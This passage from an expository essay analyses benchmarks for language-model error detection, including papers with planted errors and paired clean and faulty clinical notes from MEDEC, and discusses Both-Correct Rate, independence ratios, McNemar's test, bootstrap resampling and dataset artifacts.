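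Even untouched originals are useful, though, because they show how a stricter reviewer treats sound work. Adding the reports lowered Gemini's average score for the *original* papers by 1.39 points, nearly three times the revised reviewer's half-point gap between those papers and the ones corrupted by GPT-5. Tu and colleagues describe the revised reviews as stricter and more discriminating, but the overall scores support "stricter" better than "more discriminating". The gap between original and corrupted papers widened slightly with Gemini as the reviewer (from 0.42 to 0.50 for errors by GPT-5, and from 0.72 to 0.74 for errors by o4-mini), and it narrowed with GPT-5 as the reviewer (from 0.64 to 0.48 and from 0.86 to 0.65, respectively). The comments, which Tu and colleagues consider more important, may have improved in ways the scores don't reflect. But someone who had only the corrupted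 papers would see their scores fall and might conclude that the reviewer had become much better at noticing errors.

The lack of clean material is a bigger problem when the planted errors become training data. Tu and colleagues trained small models on 5,161 examples and tested them on sections of papers from a different conference. When the models could report one error per section, Qwen3-8B's F1 rose from 16.6 to 55.1, ahead of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at 50.6. The test errors came mainly from GPT-5 and o4-mini, which had also planted some of the errors in the training data. So the small model may have learned to find mistakes, or to recognise how these two models write when they insert one. Part of the training also penalised empty responses. If that included an empty list of errors, it encouraged the model to report an error in every section. The test couldn't detect this because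 every test section contained a planted error.

### When one false alarm disqualifies a run

*SciReview* (2026) had human experts plant the errors. Each task starts with a research text by one expert, and another specialist adds a few errors that look plausible where they appear but have serious consequences. The rules exclude mistakes that a reader could find by looking up a fact. Like *FLAWS*, *SciReview* calibrated the difficulty of its errors against existing models.

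The benchmark tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These are the most recent scores in this group of tests, although all three companies have since released newer models. No model found every error in more than one of the texts. GPT-5.4 had the highest average recall (sensitivity), at 62%. When a single false positive disqualified a run, its score dropped to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 45%. The expert judges also rated Gemini's reviews the highest.

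A simple model shows what sort of behaviour would produce these figures. Suppose false positives occur independently, with an average of m per run, and that they have nothing to do with how many real errors the model finds. The share of runs without any is then e^−m, and:

score with the penalty = recall × e^−m

For GPT-5.4, e^−m is 10/62, so m is about 1.8. Gemini's recall was at most 62%, so its e^−m is at least 45/62 and its m is at most about 0.3. A difference of one or two extra complaints per text is enough to reverse the ranking. Whether it should depends on the use. An author checking a draft might accept two unnecessary comments to find one more real error, but a journal that rejects papers automatically can't tolerate them.

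A second description of *SciReview* suggests that high recall without a penalty can come from matching surface patterns instead of working through the argument. The drop doesn't show this, because a model that reasons carefully and reports every doubt would also have many false positives, some of which might be real weaknesses that the experts hadn't listed. The clean text, from before errors were planted, is useful here too. If GPT-5.4 makes the same complaint about the clean text, it isn't responding to the planted error, and an expert can decide whether the complaint is justified. If the complaint appears only in the altered text and doesn't match any planted error, it may be a reaction to the editing, and a harmlessly edited version would show how common such reactions are.

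### Showing both versions at once

In all of these tests, a reviewer or model sees one version of a paper at a time. Some evaluations instead show a judge the sound and altered versions together and ask which is better. This is much easier, because the two texts are nearly identical and the judge can go straight to the sentence that differs.

Invented figures for the sleep study show how large the difference can be. Suppose a judge recognises the false rule 90% of the time when it examines the right sentence closely, but examines only a third of the sentences that closely when reading a report from start to finish. With one report, it finds the fault in 30% of cases. With both reports, it recognises the fault in 90% of cases and guesses correctly in half of the rest, which gives 95%. The judge's knowledge of statistics is the same in both tests, so the difference comes from having to search.

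A judge can sometimes spot the altered sentence without being able to assess it. If only one version of a paper includes a long explanation of why a choice is fair, the judge may infer that someone added it to cover for a flaw. A harmless edit to the sound version would remove this clue.

A choice between two versions also can't produce a false-alarm rate, because one version is always faulty and the judge knows it. A judge that considers every paper deeply flawed can still get every pair right by choosing the worse version. The tester can partly correct this by mixing in pairs of an original and a harmlessly edited copy, and by letting the judge answer that neither is faulty.

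A test of code review should show the original and altered versions side by side, because programmers normally see the old lines next to the new ones when they review a proposed change. This presentation also suits the checking of test items. Dycke and Gurevych highlighted the edits for their annotators, who only had to judge whether each one damaged the paper. But it is a poor way to judge how hard an error is to find. In the first ease filter in *FLAWS*, a model sees the original passage, the altered passage and an explanation of the error, then judges whether another model could easily find it. Someone who already knows the answer tends to be bad at judging this, which may be why Xi and colleagues added a second filter in which the model has to search for the error itself.

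## Scoring both versions of an item: evidence from clinical notes

A detector that reads one report at a time has no information about which reports are twins, but the tester knows the pairs and can compare the two verdicts afterwards. Zhang and Beheshti (2026) did this with clinical notes in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*. They gave 15 language models four sets of notes, in English, Chinese and Japanese, and asked whether each note contained a medical error.

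The largest set comes from a benchmark described in *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024). It uses medical exam questions, which describe a patient and offer several answers. Annotators wrote the right answer into the description to make a clean note, and a wrong answer to make a faulty one. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) reprints a short example about a person with an overactive enzyme. The faulty note ends "The patient has homocystinuria", but the correct diagnosis is gout.

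This method automatically gives the clean note a sham edit, because the same group of annotators added an answer to both versions. The match isn't exact, because the answer can be in different places in the two twins. The annotators placed answers both in the middle of the text and at the end, and Ben Abacha and colleagues then picked one clean and one faulty version at random. Because the choice was random, placement shouldn't favour either class.

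MEDEC doesn't record which notes belong together, so Zhang and Beheshti matched them by shared words. This gave 286 pairs and left 25 faulty notes without a twin. They took another 104 English and 100 Chinese pairs from *MedErrBench* (2026), and 190 Japanese pairs from the MedRECT benchmark.

### The four outcomes of a pair

Suppose a detector judges 100 pairs of notes, one note at a time, with these invented results:

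| | Clean note flagged | Clean note not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty note flagged | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Faulty note not flagged | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

The detector classifies both notes correctly in 20 of the 100 pairs, so its *Both-Correct Rate* is 20%. It flags both notes in 50 pairs and neither in 24. In the remaining 6, it flags the clean note and passes the faulty one. The Both-Correct Rate applies to sets of two the idea of contrast-set consistency from Gardner and colleagues.

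The totals give a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 44%. If the verdict on one twin had no connection with the verdict on the other, the two rates would simply multiply:

Both-Correct Rate under independence = sensitivity × specificity = 0.70 × 0.44 = 30.8%

Whatever the connection, there is an upper limit. Every both-correct pair contains one of the 70 flagged faulty notes and one of the 44 unflagged clean notes, so there can't be more than 44 such pairs. In general:

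Both-Correct Rate ≤ the smaller of sensitivity and specificity

A detector that flags every note has a specificity of zero, so its Both-Correct Rate is zero too. Its F1 score still looks respectable. With equal numbers of faulty and clean notes, its precision (the share of flags that are correct) is ½ and its recall (sensitivity) is 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × ½ × 1 / (½ + 1) = 2/3

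One more relation will be useful below. The 50 pairs with two flags add equally to the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, so they cancel when we subtract one from the other:

both-correct share − reversed share = sensitivity − false-alarm rate

Here that is 20 − 6 = 70 − 56 = 14 points. This is the same quantity as the fault effect in the comparison of sham-edited and faulty reports, and the same subtraction removed the effect of guessing from the vulnerability scores.

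### What the models scored

Zhang and Beheshti ran each model four times on every set, using two prompts and two ways of generating the answer. Thirteen of the 15 models averaged a Both-Correct Rate below 25%, the score they expect from a random classifier. The table shows seven of the models. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Both-Correct Rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sensitivity minus false-alarm rate |
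|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 28.0% | 69.4% | 51.4% | 20.8 points |
| UltraMedical 70B | 25.7% | 47.0% | 73.5% | 20.5 points |
| MedGemma 27B | 23.1% | 61.2% | 56.0% | 17.2 points |
| UltraMedical 8B | 20.0% | 43.4% | 65.0% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen 3-4B | 17.0% | 83.5% | 27.8% | 11.3 points |
| Gemma 3-27B | 10.2% | 85.2% | 21.0% | 6.2 points |
| Gemma 3-4B | 4.6% | 94.2% | 7.2% | 1.4 points |

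Gemma 3-4B comes close to the detector that flags everything. It catches 94.2% of the errors but also flags nearly all the clean notes. Medical training seems to help. MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Gemma 3-27B, does better than Gemma 3-27B on both measures. The medical model had the higher Both-Correct Rate in four of the five such comparisons.

A hospital could run any of the 15 models on its own computers. They have between 3 and 70 billion parameters and are much weaker than the best current systems. Zhang and Beheshti also ran GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, on the MEDEC notes. It got both notes right in 42.3% of pairs, compared with 24.3% for the best of the 15.

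The models ranked very differently by F1 than by Both-Correct Rate. On three of the four sets, none of the top three models by F1 was in the top three by Both-Correct Rate. On the MEDEC notes, the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest Both-Correct Rates, between 4.5% and 5.9%. The rankings differ because frequent flagging raises F1 and lowers the Both-Correct Rate. Across the 60 combinations of model and test set, the share of notes flagged correlated with F1 at +0.85 and with the Both-Correct Rate at −0.49. In SciReview, too, the ranking changed once false positives counted against a model.

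Zhang and Beheshti overstate the case for pairwise scoring when they argue that, for models this inaccurate, it is the only way to separate real discrimination from a habit of saying yes or no. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, already showed that the models were doing badly. It ranged from 0.45 to 0.71 across the 240 runs, where guessing gives 0.5, and calculating it doesn't require knowing which notes are twins. The misleading rankings are mostly a problem with F1.

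The prompt also affected the results greatly. One prompt asked for an ordinary clinical review, and the other told the model to prefer "no error" when a note was ambiguous. In one pair of runs on the MEDEC notes, Qwen 3-8B flagged 85.9% of notes with the first prompt and 14.1% with the second, while its balanced accuracy hardly changed (0.533 and 0.511). The cautious prompt raised the model's threshold for flagging a note without making it better at recognising errors. Llama 3.1-70B's Both-Correct Rate on the English MedErrBench notes ranged from 9.0% to 45.2% over its four runs.

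The Both-Correct Rate depends so much on the threshold that a score without one would help. Both prompts also called for a confidence rating from 0 to 100. A tester could combine the verdict and the confidence into a suspicion score, then count how often the faulty note scores higher than its twin.

### Where the 25% comes from

A detector that flags each note independently with probability p gets both notes in a pair right with probability p(1 − p), as with the vulnerability pairs. That is 25% if it flags half of all notes, and less otherwise. For example, a detector that flags nine notes in ten gets both right in 9% of pairs.

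A detector that reads only the text the twins share, and always gives the same verdict on the same text, has a Both-Correct Rate of 0. If it flags every note about a newborn, for instance, it flags both versions of each newborn's note. Its verdicts carry no less information about the errors than the coin-tosser's do. The coin-tosser gets both versions right in 25% of pairs only because it is inconsistent, and for the same reason it gets both wrong in another 25%.

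A model that scores below 25% may therefore still be better than guessing, and may even be able to tell the twins apart. In one run on the MEDEC notes with the cautious prompt, UltraMedical 70B flagged only about 63 of the 597 notes, and 78% of those flags were correct, although just 52% of the notes contained an error. Its sensitivity was 15.8%, so its Both-Correct Rate couldn't have been higher than about 16%. Random guessing would have scored higher on pairs, but the model's list would be much more useful to a doctor with time to check only 63 notes.

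The same problem affects how models rank in the table above. UltraMedical 8B has a higher Both-Correct Rate than Qwen 3-4B (20.0% against 17.0%), but Qwen 3-4B has the larger gap between sensitivity and false-alarm rate. The Both-Correct Rate penalises a model for flagging too much or too little, as well as for failing to react to the error. Sometimes we want that, but the rate shouldn't be the only measure of whether a model can recognise the fault.

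Zhang and Beheshti recognise that 25% is a special case, and recommend a more general measure, the *independence ratio*:

independence ratio = Both-Correct Rate / (sensitivity × specificity)

It averaged 0.73 and was below 1 for all 60 combinations of model and test set. They conclude, correctly, that a model's verdicts on the two twins are connected. But twins share nearly all their text, so we should expect that from any detector that finds some cases more suspicious than others. The algebra makes the connection explicit:

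Both-Correct Rate = sensitivity × specificity − covariance of the two verdicts

The covariance is positive when a flag on one twin makes a flag on the other more likely. In the invented example it is 0.108, which lowers the rate from 30.8% to 20%, a ratio of 0.65.

A low ratio isn't evidence of poor discrimination either. Suppose a second detector has the same sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 44%, but its verdicts on twins are independent. It gets about 31 pairs right and reverses 17, compared with 20 and 6 for the first detector. Correct pairs exceed reversed pairs by 14 for both detectors, because that difference depends only on the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. With those two rates fixed, every extra correct pair comes with an extra reversed pair. The second detector has a ratio of 1 because it gives twins different verdicts more often.

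Zhang and Beheshti also make the ratio too low by averaging sensitivity and specificity over a model's four runs before multiplying them. Qwen 3-8B flagged most of the MEDEC notes with one prompt and few with the other, so both of its averages are about 52% and their product is 27%, but the product was never above 17% in any single run. When the two rates are multiplied within each run and then averaged, the ratio for the MEDEC notes rises from the published 0.685 to about 0.82. Mixing the prompts therefore accounts for nearly half of the apparent departure from independence on these notes, though some connection between the verdicts remains.

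### Quoting the right sentence and flagging both notes

The prompts also told the models to quote the passage they thought was wrong. Zhang and Beheshti used these quotations to study the pairs in which a model flagged both notes. On the MEDEC notes, the models quoted the sentence with the planted error in 69% of the faulty notes, whereas a random choice would be right 12.6% of the time. In 38% of the pairs, on average, they quoted both that sentence and its counterpart in the clean note. In the enzyme example, such a model would object to homocystinuria in one note and to gout in the other. The models quoted neither sentence in only 18% of the pairs.

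Zhang and Beheshti conclude that the models can find the relevant evidence but can't judge it. The claim that they can't judge it is well supported. The claim that they can find it may overstate their ability, because the answer sentence in an exam-based note is easy to recognise by its form. It usually states a diagnosis or a treatment, while the rest of the note describes symptoms and test results.

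Gema, Lee and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence of this in *Edinburgh Clinical NLP at MEDIQA-CORR 2024*. They trained BERT-base, a small general-purpose language model, to mark the wrong passage in notes known to contain an error. Its markings scored about 80 out of 100 for overlap with the actual wrong passages in MEDEC's exam-based notes, but about 4 in real hospital notes. BERT-base has little medical knowledge, so it had probably learned what an inserted exam answer looks like. Nearly all the training material came from the exams, so other differences between exam questions and hospital notes may also have contributed to the drop.

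A fairer baseline than a random sentence would be a rule that always quotes the sentence stating the diagnosis or treatment. Zhang and Beheshti accept that some hits may occur because the medical terms are prominent. They repeated the analysis with a different way of matching quotations to sentences and got 65% to 67%, which shows that their measurement is reliable but doesn't test this explanation.

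### McNemar's test

The invented detector got 20 pairs right and reversed 6. A tester can check whether chance could explain that split with a test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It leaves out the 74 pairs in which both notes got the same verdict, since they don't show which note the detector judged worse. If the error made no difference, each of the other 26 pairs would be equally likely to come out either way. The chance that 26 coin tosses split 20 to 6 or more unevenly, in either direction, is 0.009.

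With more pairs, the usual approximation is:

χ² = (both correct − reversed)² / (both correct + reversed) = 14² / 26 = 7.5

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, so this detector reacts to the errors even though its Both-Correct Rate is below 25%. The second detector, whose verdicts are independent, has a better Both-Correct Rate but a χ² of only 14² / 48 = 4.1. Its extra reversed pairs make the same 14-point difference less certain.

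If the tester treated the notes as unrelated and compared 70 flags out of 100 with 56 out of 100, the p-value would be about 0.04. Pairing gives a clearer result because some cases look more suspicious than others whichever answer they contain, and comparing each note with its own twin removes that variation.

The same test can compare two detectors on the same pairs. The tester counts the pairs that only detector A gets fully right and the pairs that only detector B does, ignoring those on which both succeed or both fail. If A alone succeeds on 15 pairs and B alone on 5, the p-value is 0.04. The comparison requires each detector's verdict on every note, which many papers don't publish. *MedHELM MEDEC*, a page from the Stanford lab AIMS, provides 13 models' right and wrong verdicts on MEDEC's 597 exam-based test notes. Anyone who matches up the twins could calculate pairwise scores for those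 models without running them again.

### Resampling whole pairs

McNemar's test gives a p-value but no margin of error. The tester can estimate one with the bootstrap described earlier for surface probes, again drawing whole pairs.

For the invented detector, drawing pairs gives the 14-point difference a standard error of about 4.9 points and a 95% interval from roughly 4 to 24. If the tester drew faulty and clean notes separately, the standard error would be about 6.8 points and the interval would run from 1 to 27, which is too wide because drawing separately breaks the link between twins. The tester also couldn't calculate a Both-Correct Rate, since many of the drawn notes would have no partner. When a model judges each pair several times, as in the clinical study, the tester should keep all the verdicts on a pair together, because repeated runs don't add new patients.

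The margins that Zhang and Beheshti report show how much a model's score varied over its four runs, not how much it would vary with different notes. A rough calculation from the published rates and the number of pairs puts the standard error of Qwen 3-32B's average at up to 1.9 points. The model averaged 28.0%, but its true average could be anywhere from about 24% to 32%, so it may not belong above the 25% line. MedGemma 27B, at 23.1%, isn't clearly below the line. The models near the bottom of the ranking are too far from it for this uncertainty to matter.

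### When faulty notes share a clean twin

Both methods assume that the pairs are independent. The Japanese set violates this assumption because its 190 faulty notes share only 105 clean ones. If four faulty notes have the same clean twin, a single false alarm on that twin affects four pairs, and McNemar's test counts one verdict as four. The same problem arises whenever a tester plants several faults in one original, as Dycke and Gurevych did with research papers.

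In the bootstrap, the tester can resample clean notes instead of pairs, keeping every faulty note matched to each clean note drawn. If all the pairs sharing a clean note always came out the same way, and every clean note had equally many partners, the 190 pairs would contain only as much information as 105 independent ones. The margin of error should then be √(190/105), or about 1.35, times as wide as it would be for 190 independent pairs. It would be wider still if a few clean notes had most of the partners. The actual ratio is probably lower, because a detector can flag one faulty note and miss another that has the same clean twin.

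The simplest remedy for McNemar's test is to choose one faulty note at random for each clean one and test the resulting 105 pairs. This discards data, but repeating it with different random choices shows whether the conclusion depends on which notes were chosen.

Zhang and Beheshti warn that sharing clean notes may exaggerate the connection between verdicts within a pair. Sharing makes the estimate less certain, but it would exaggerate the connection only if the clean notes with many partners were unusual, for instance if they were especially likely to cause false alarms. The published independence ratio for the Japanese set is 0.77, closer to 1 than the ratios for the MEDEC notes (0.69) and the Chinese notes (0.62), where every faulty note has its own twin.

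### A perfect score without any medicine

A detector can get a high Both-Correct Rate by using any difference between the twins, but not by using anything they share, such as the topic or the patient's age. If the annotators had written "The patient is diagnosed with" before every wrong answer and "The patient has" before every right one, a search for "diagnosed with" would get both notes right in 100% of pairs, and the result of McNemar's test would be highly significant. Neither statistic can show whether a detector reacted to the fault or to an artifact of how it was inserted.

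The answers in MEDEC are a possible source of artifacts. Exam writers need plausible wrong answers, and they may use some diseases and drugs as wrong answers more often than as right ones. A detector trained on enough notes could learn to flag those names as errors regardless of the patient's details.

No published audit seems to test MEDEC for artifacts of this kind. The nearest thing is a competition based on the benchmark, reported in *Overview of the MEDIQA-CORR 2024 Shared Task* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024). Seventeen teams submitted systems, and most of the leading ones used large language models, but the system that came second at flagging faulty notes used a much simpler classifier. Saeed (2024), in *MediFact at MEDIQA-CORR 2024*, trained a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two classes, on how often words appeared in matched faulty and correct notes.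 It classified 73.7% of the test notes correctly, compared with 65.6% for the organisers' GPT-4 system and 51.3% for always answering "error".

This word-counting classifier also compares surprisingly well with GPT-5 and with doctors. Myles and colleagues measured 66.9% for GPT-5 with the benchmark's standard prompt. Two doctors who judged 569 of the test notes scored 79.6% and 71.6%, and the classifier did about as well as one of them. These results are a reason to suspect that some words give the label away.

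It isn't proof, because associations between words can contain real medical knowledge. Saeed gives the example of a note about blisters on the lips and gums, words that point to a herpes virus. The result also seems fragile, since a variant of the system that handled sentence numbering differently scored only 50.7%. Saeed reports one combined accuracy for the exam-based and hospital notes, and no shuffled-label or pairwise score.

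The winning system flagged 86.5% of the notes correctly, but its makers had used the collection of exam questions from which the MEDEC notes come, and the organisers warn that this probably leaked test data. A system can also separate twins by finding the original question and looking up the official answer, which would get most pairs right without assessing the patient. A surface probe wouldn't reveal this, because the cue isn't in the note. A model that memorised the questions during training would have the same advantage, and Zhang and Beheshti say they can't rule this out for GPT-5 mini or the other models.

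Improving a prompt with labelled notes could also fit it to the quirks of a dataset. Myles and colleagues had a program repeatedly rewrite GPT-5's prompt using feedback on exam-based notes, and accuracy on the whole test rose from 66.9% to 78.5%. Quirks of the exam-based notes are unlikely to explain most of the gain, because accuracy rose by 15.3 points on the hospital notes, which the program never used, and by only 9.6 points on the exam-based notes. A better threshold may account for part of both gains.

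The hospital notes have a different weakness. Medical students planted errors in 244 of 488 real notes and left the other 244 alone, so the clean notes describe different patients and have no edits. Ben Abacha and colleagues required each planted error to contradict at least two other parts of the note so that a careful reader could find it. But a detector might also recognize that a phrase had been replaced. Including the original of every altered note would have given the benchmark pairs, and the students could have replaced a phrase in each original with a synonym as a sham edit.

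A tester can look for artifacts in the exam-based notes by giving a classifier only the answer sentence from each note. A few answers would be wrong for any patient, but the others, such as "The patient has gout," can't be judged right or wrong without information about the patient. A classifier that predicts the label from those sentences must therefore be using an artifact. The tester should train it on some exam questions and test it on others, keeping twins in the same set, and then subtract its reversed pairs from its both-correct pairs. If the result is well above zero, a detector could get the same advantage on the full notes without knowing any medicine.
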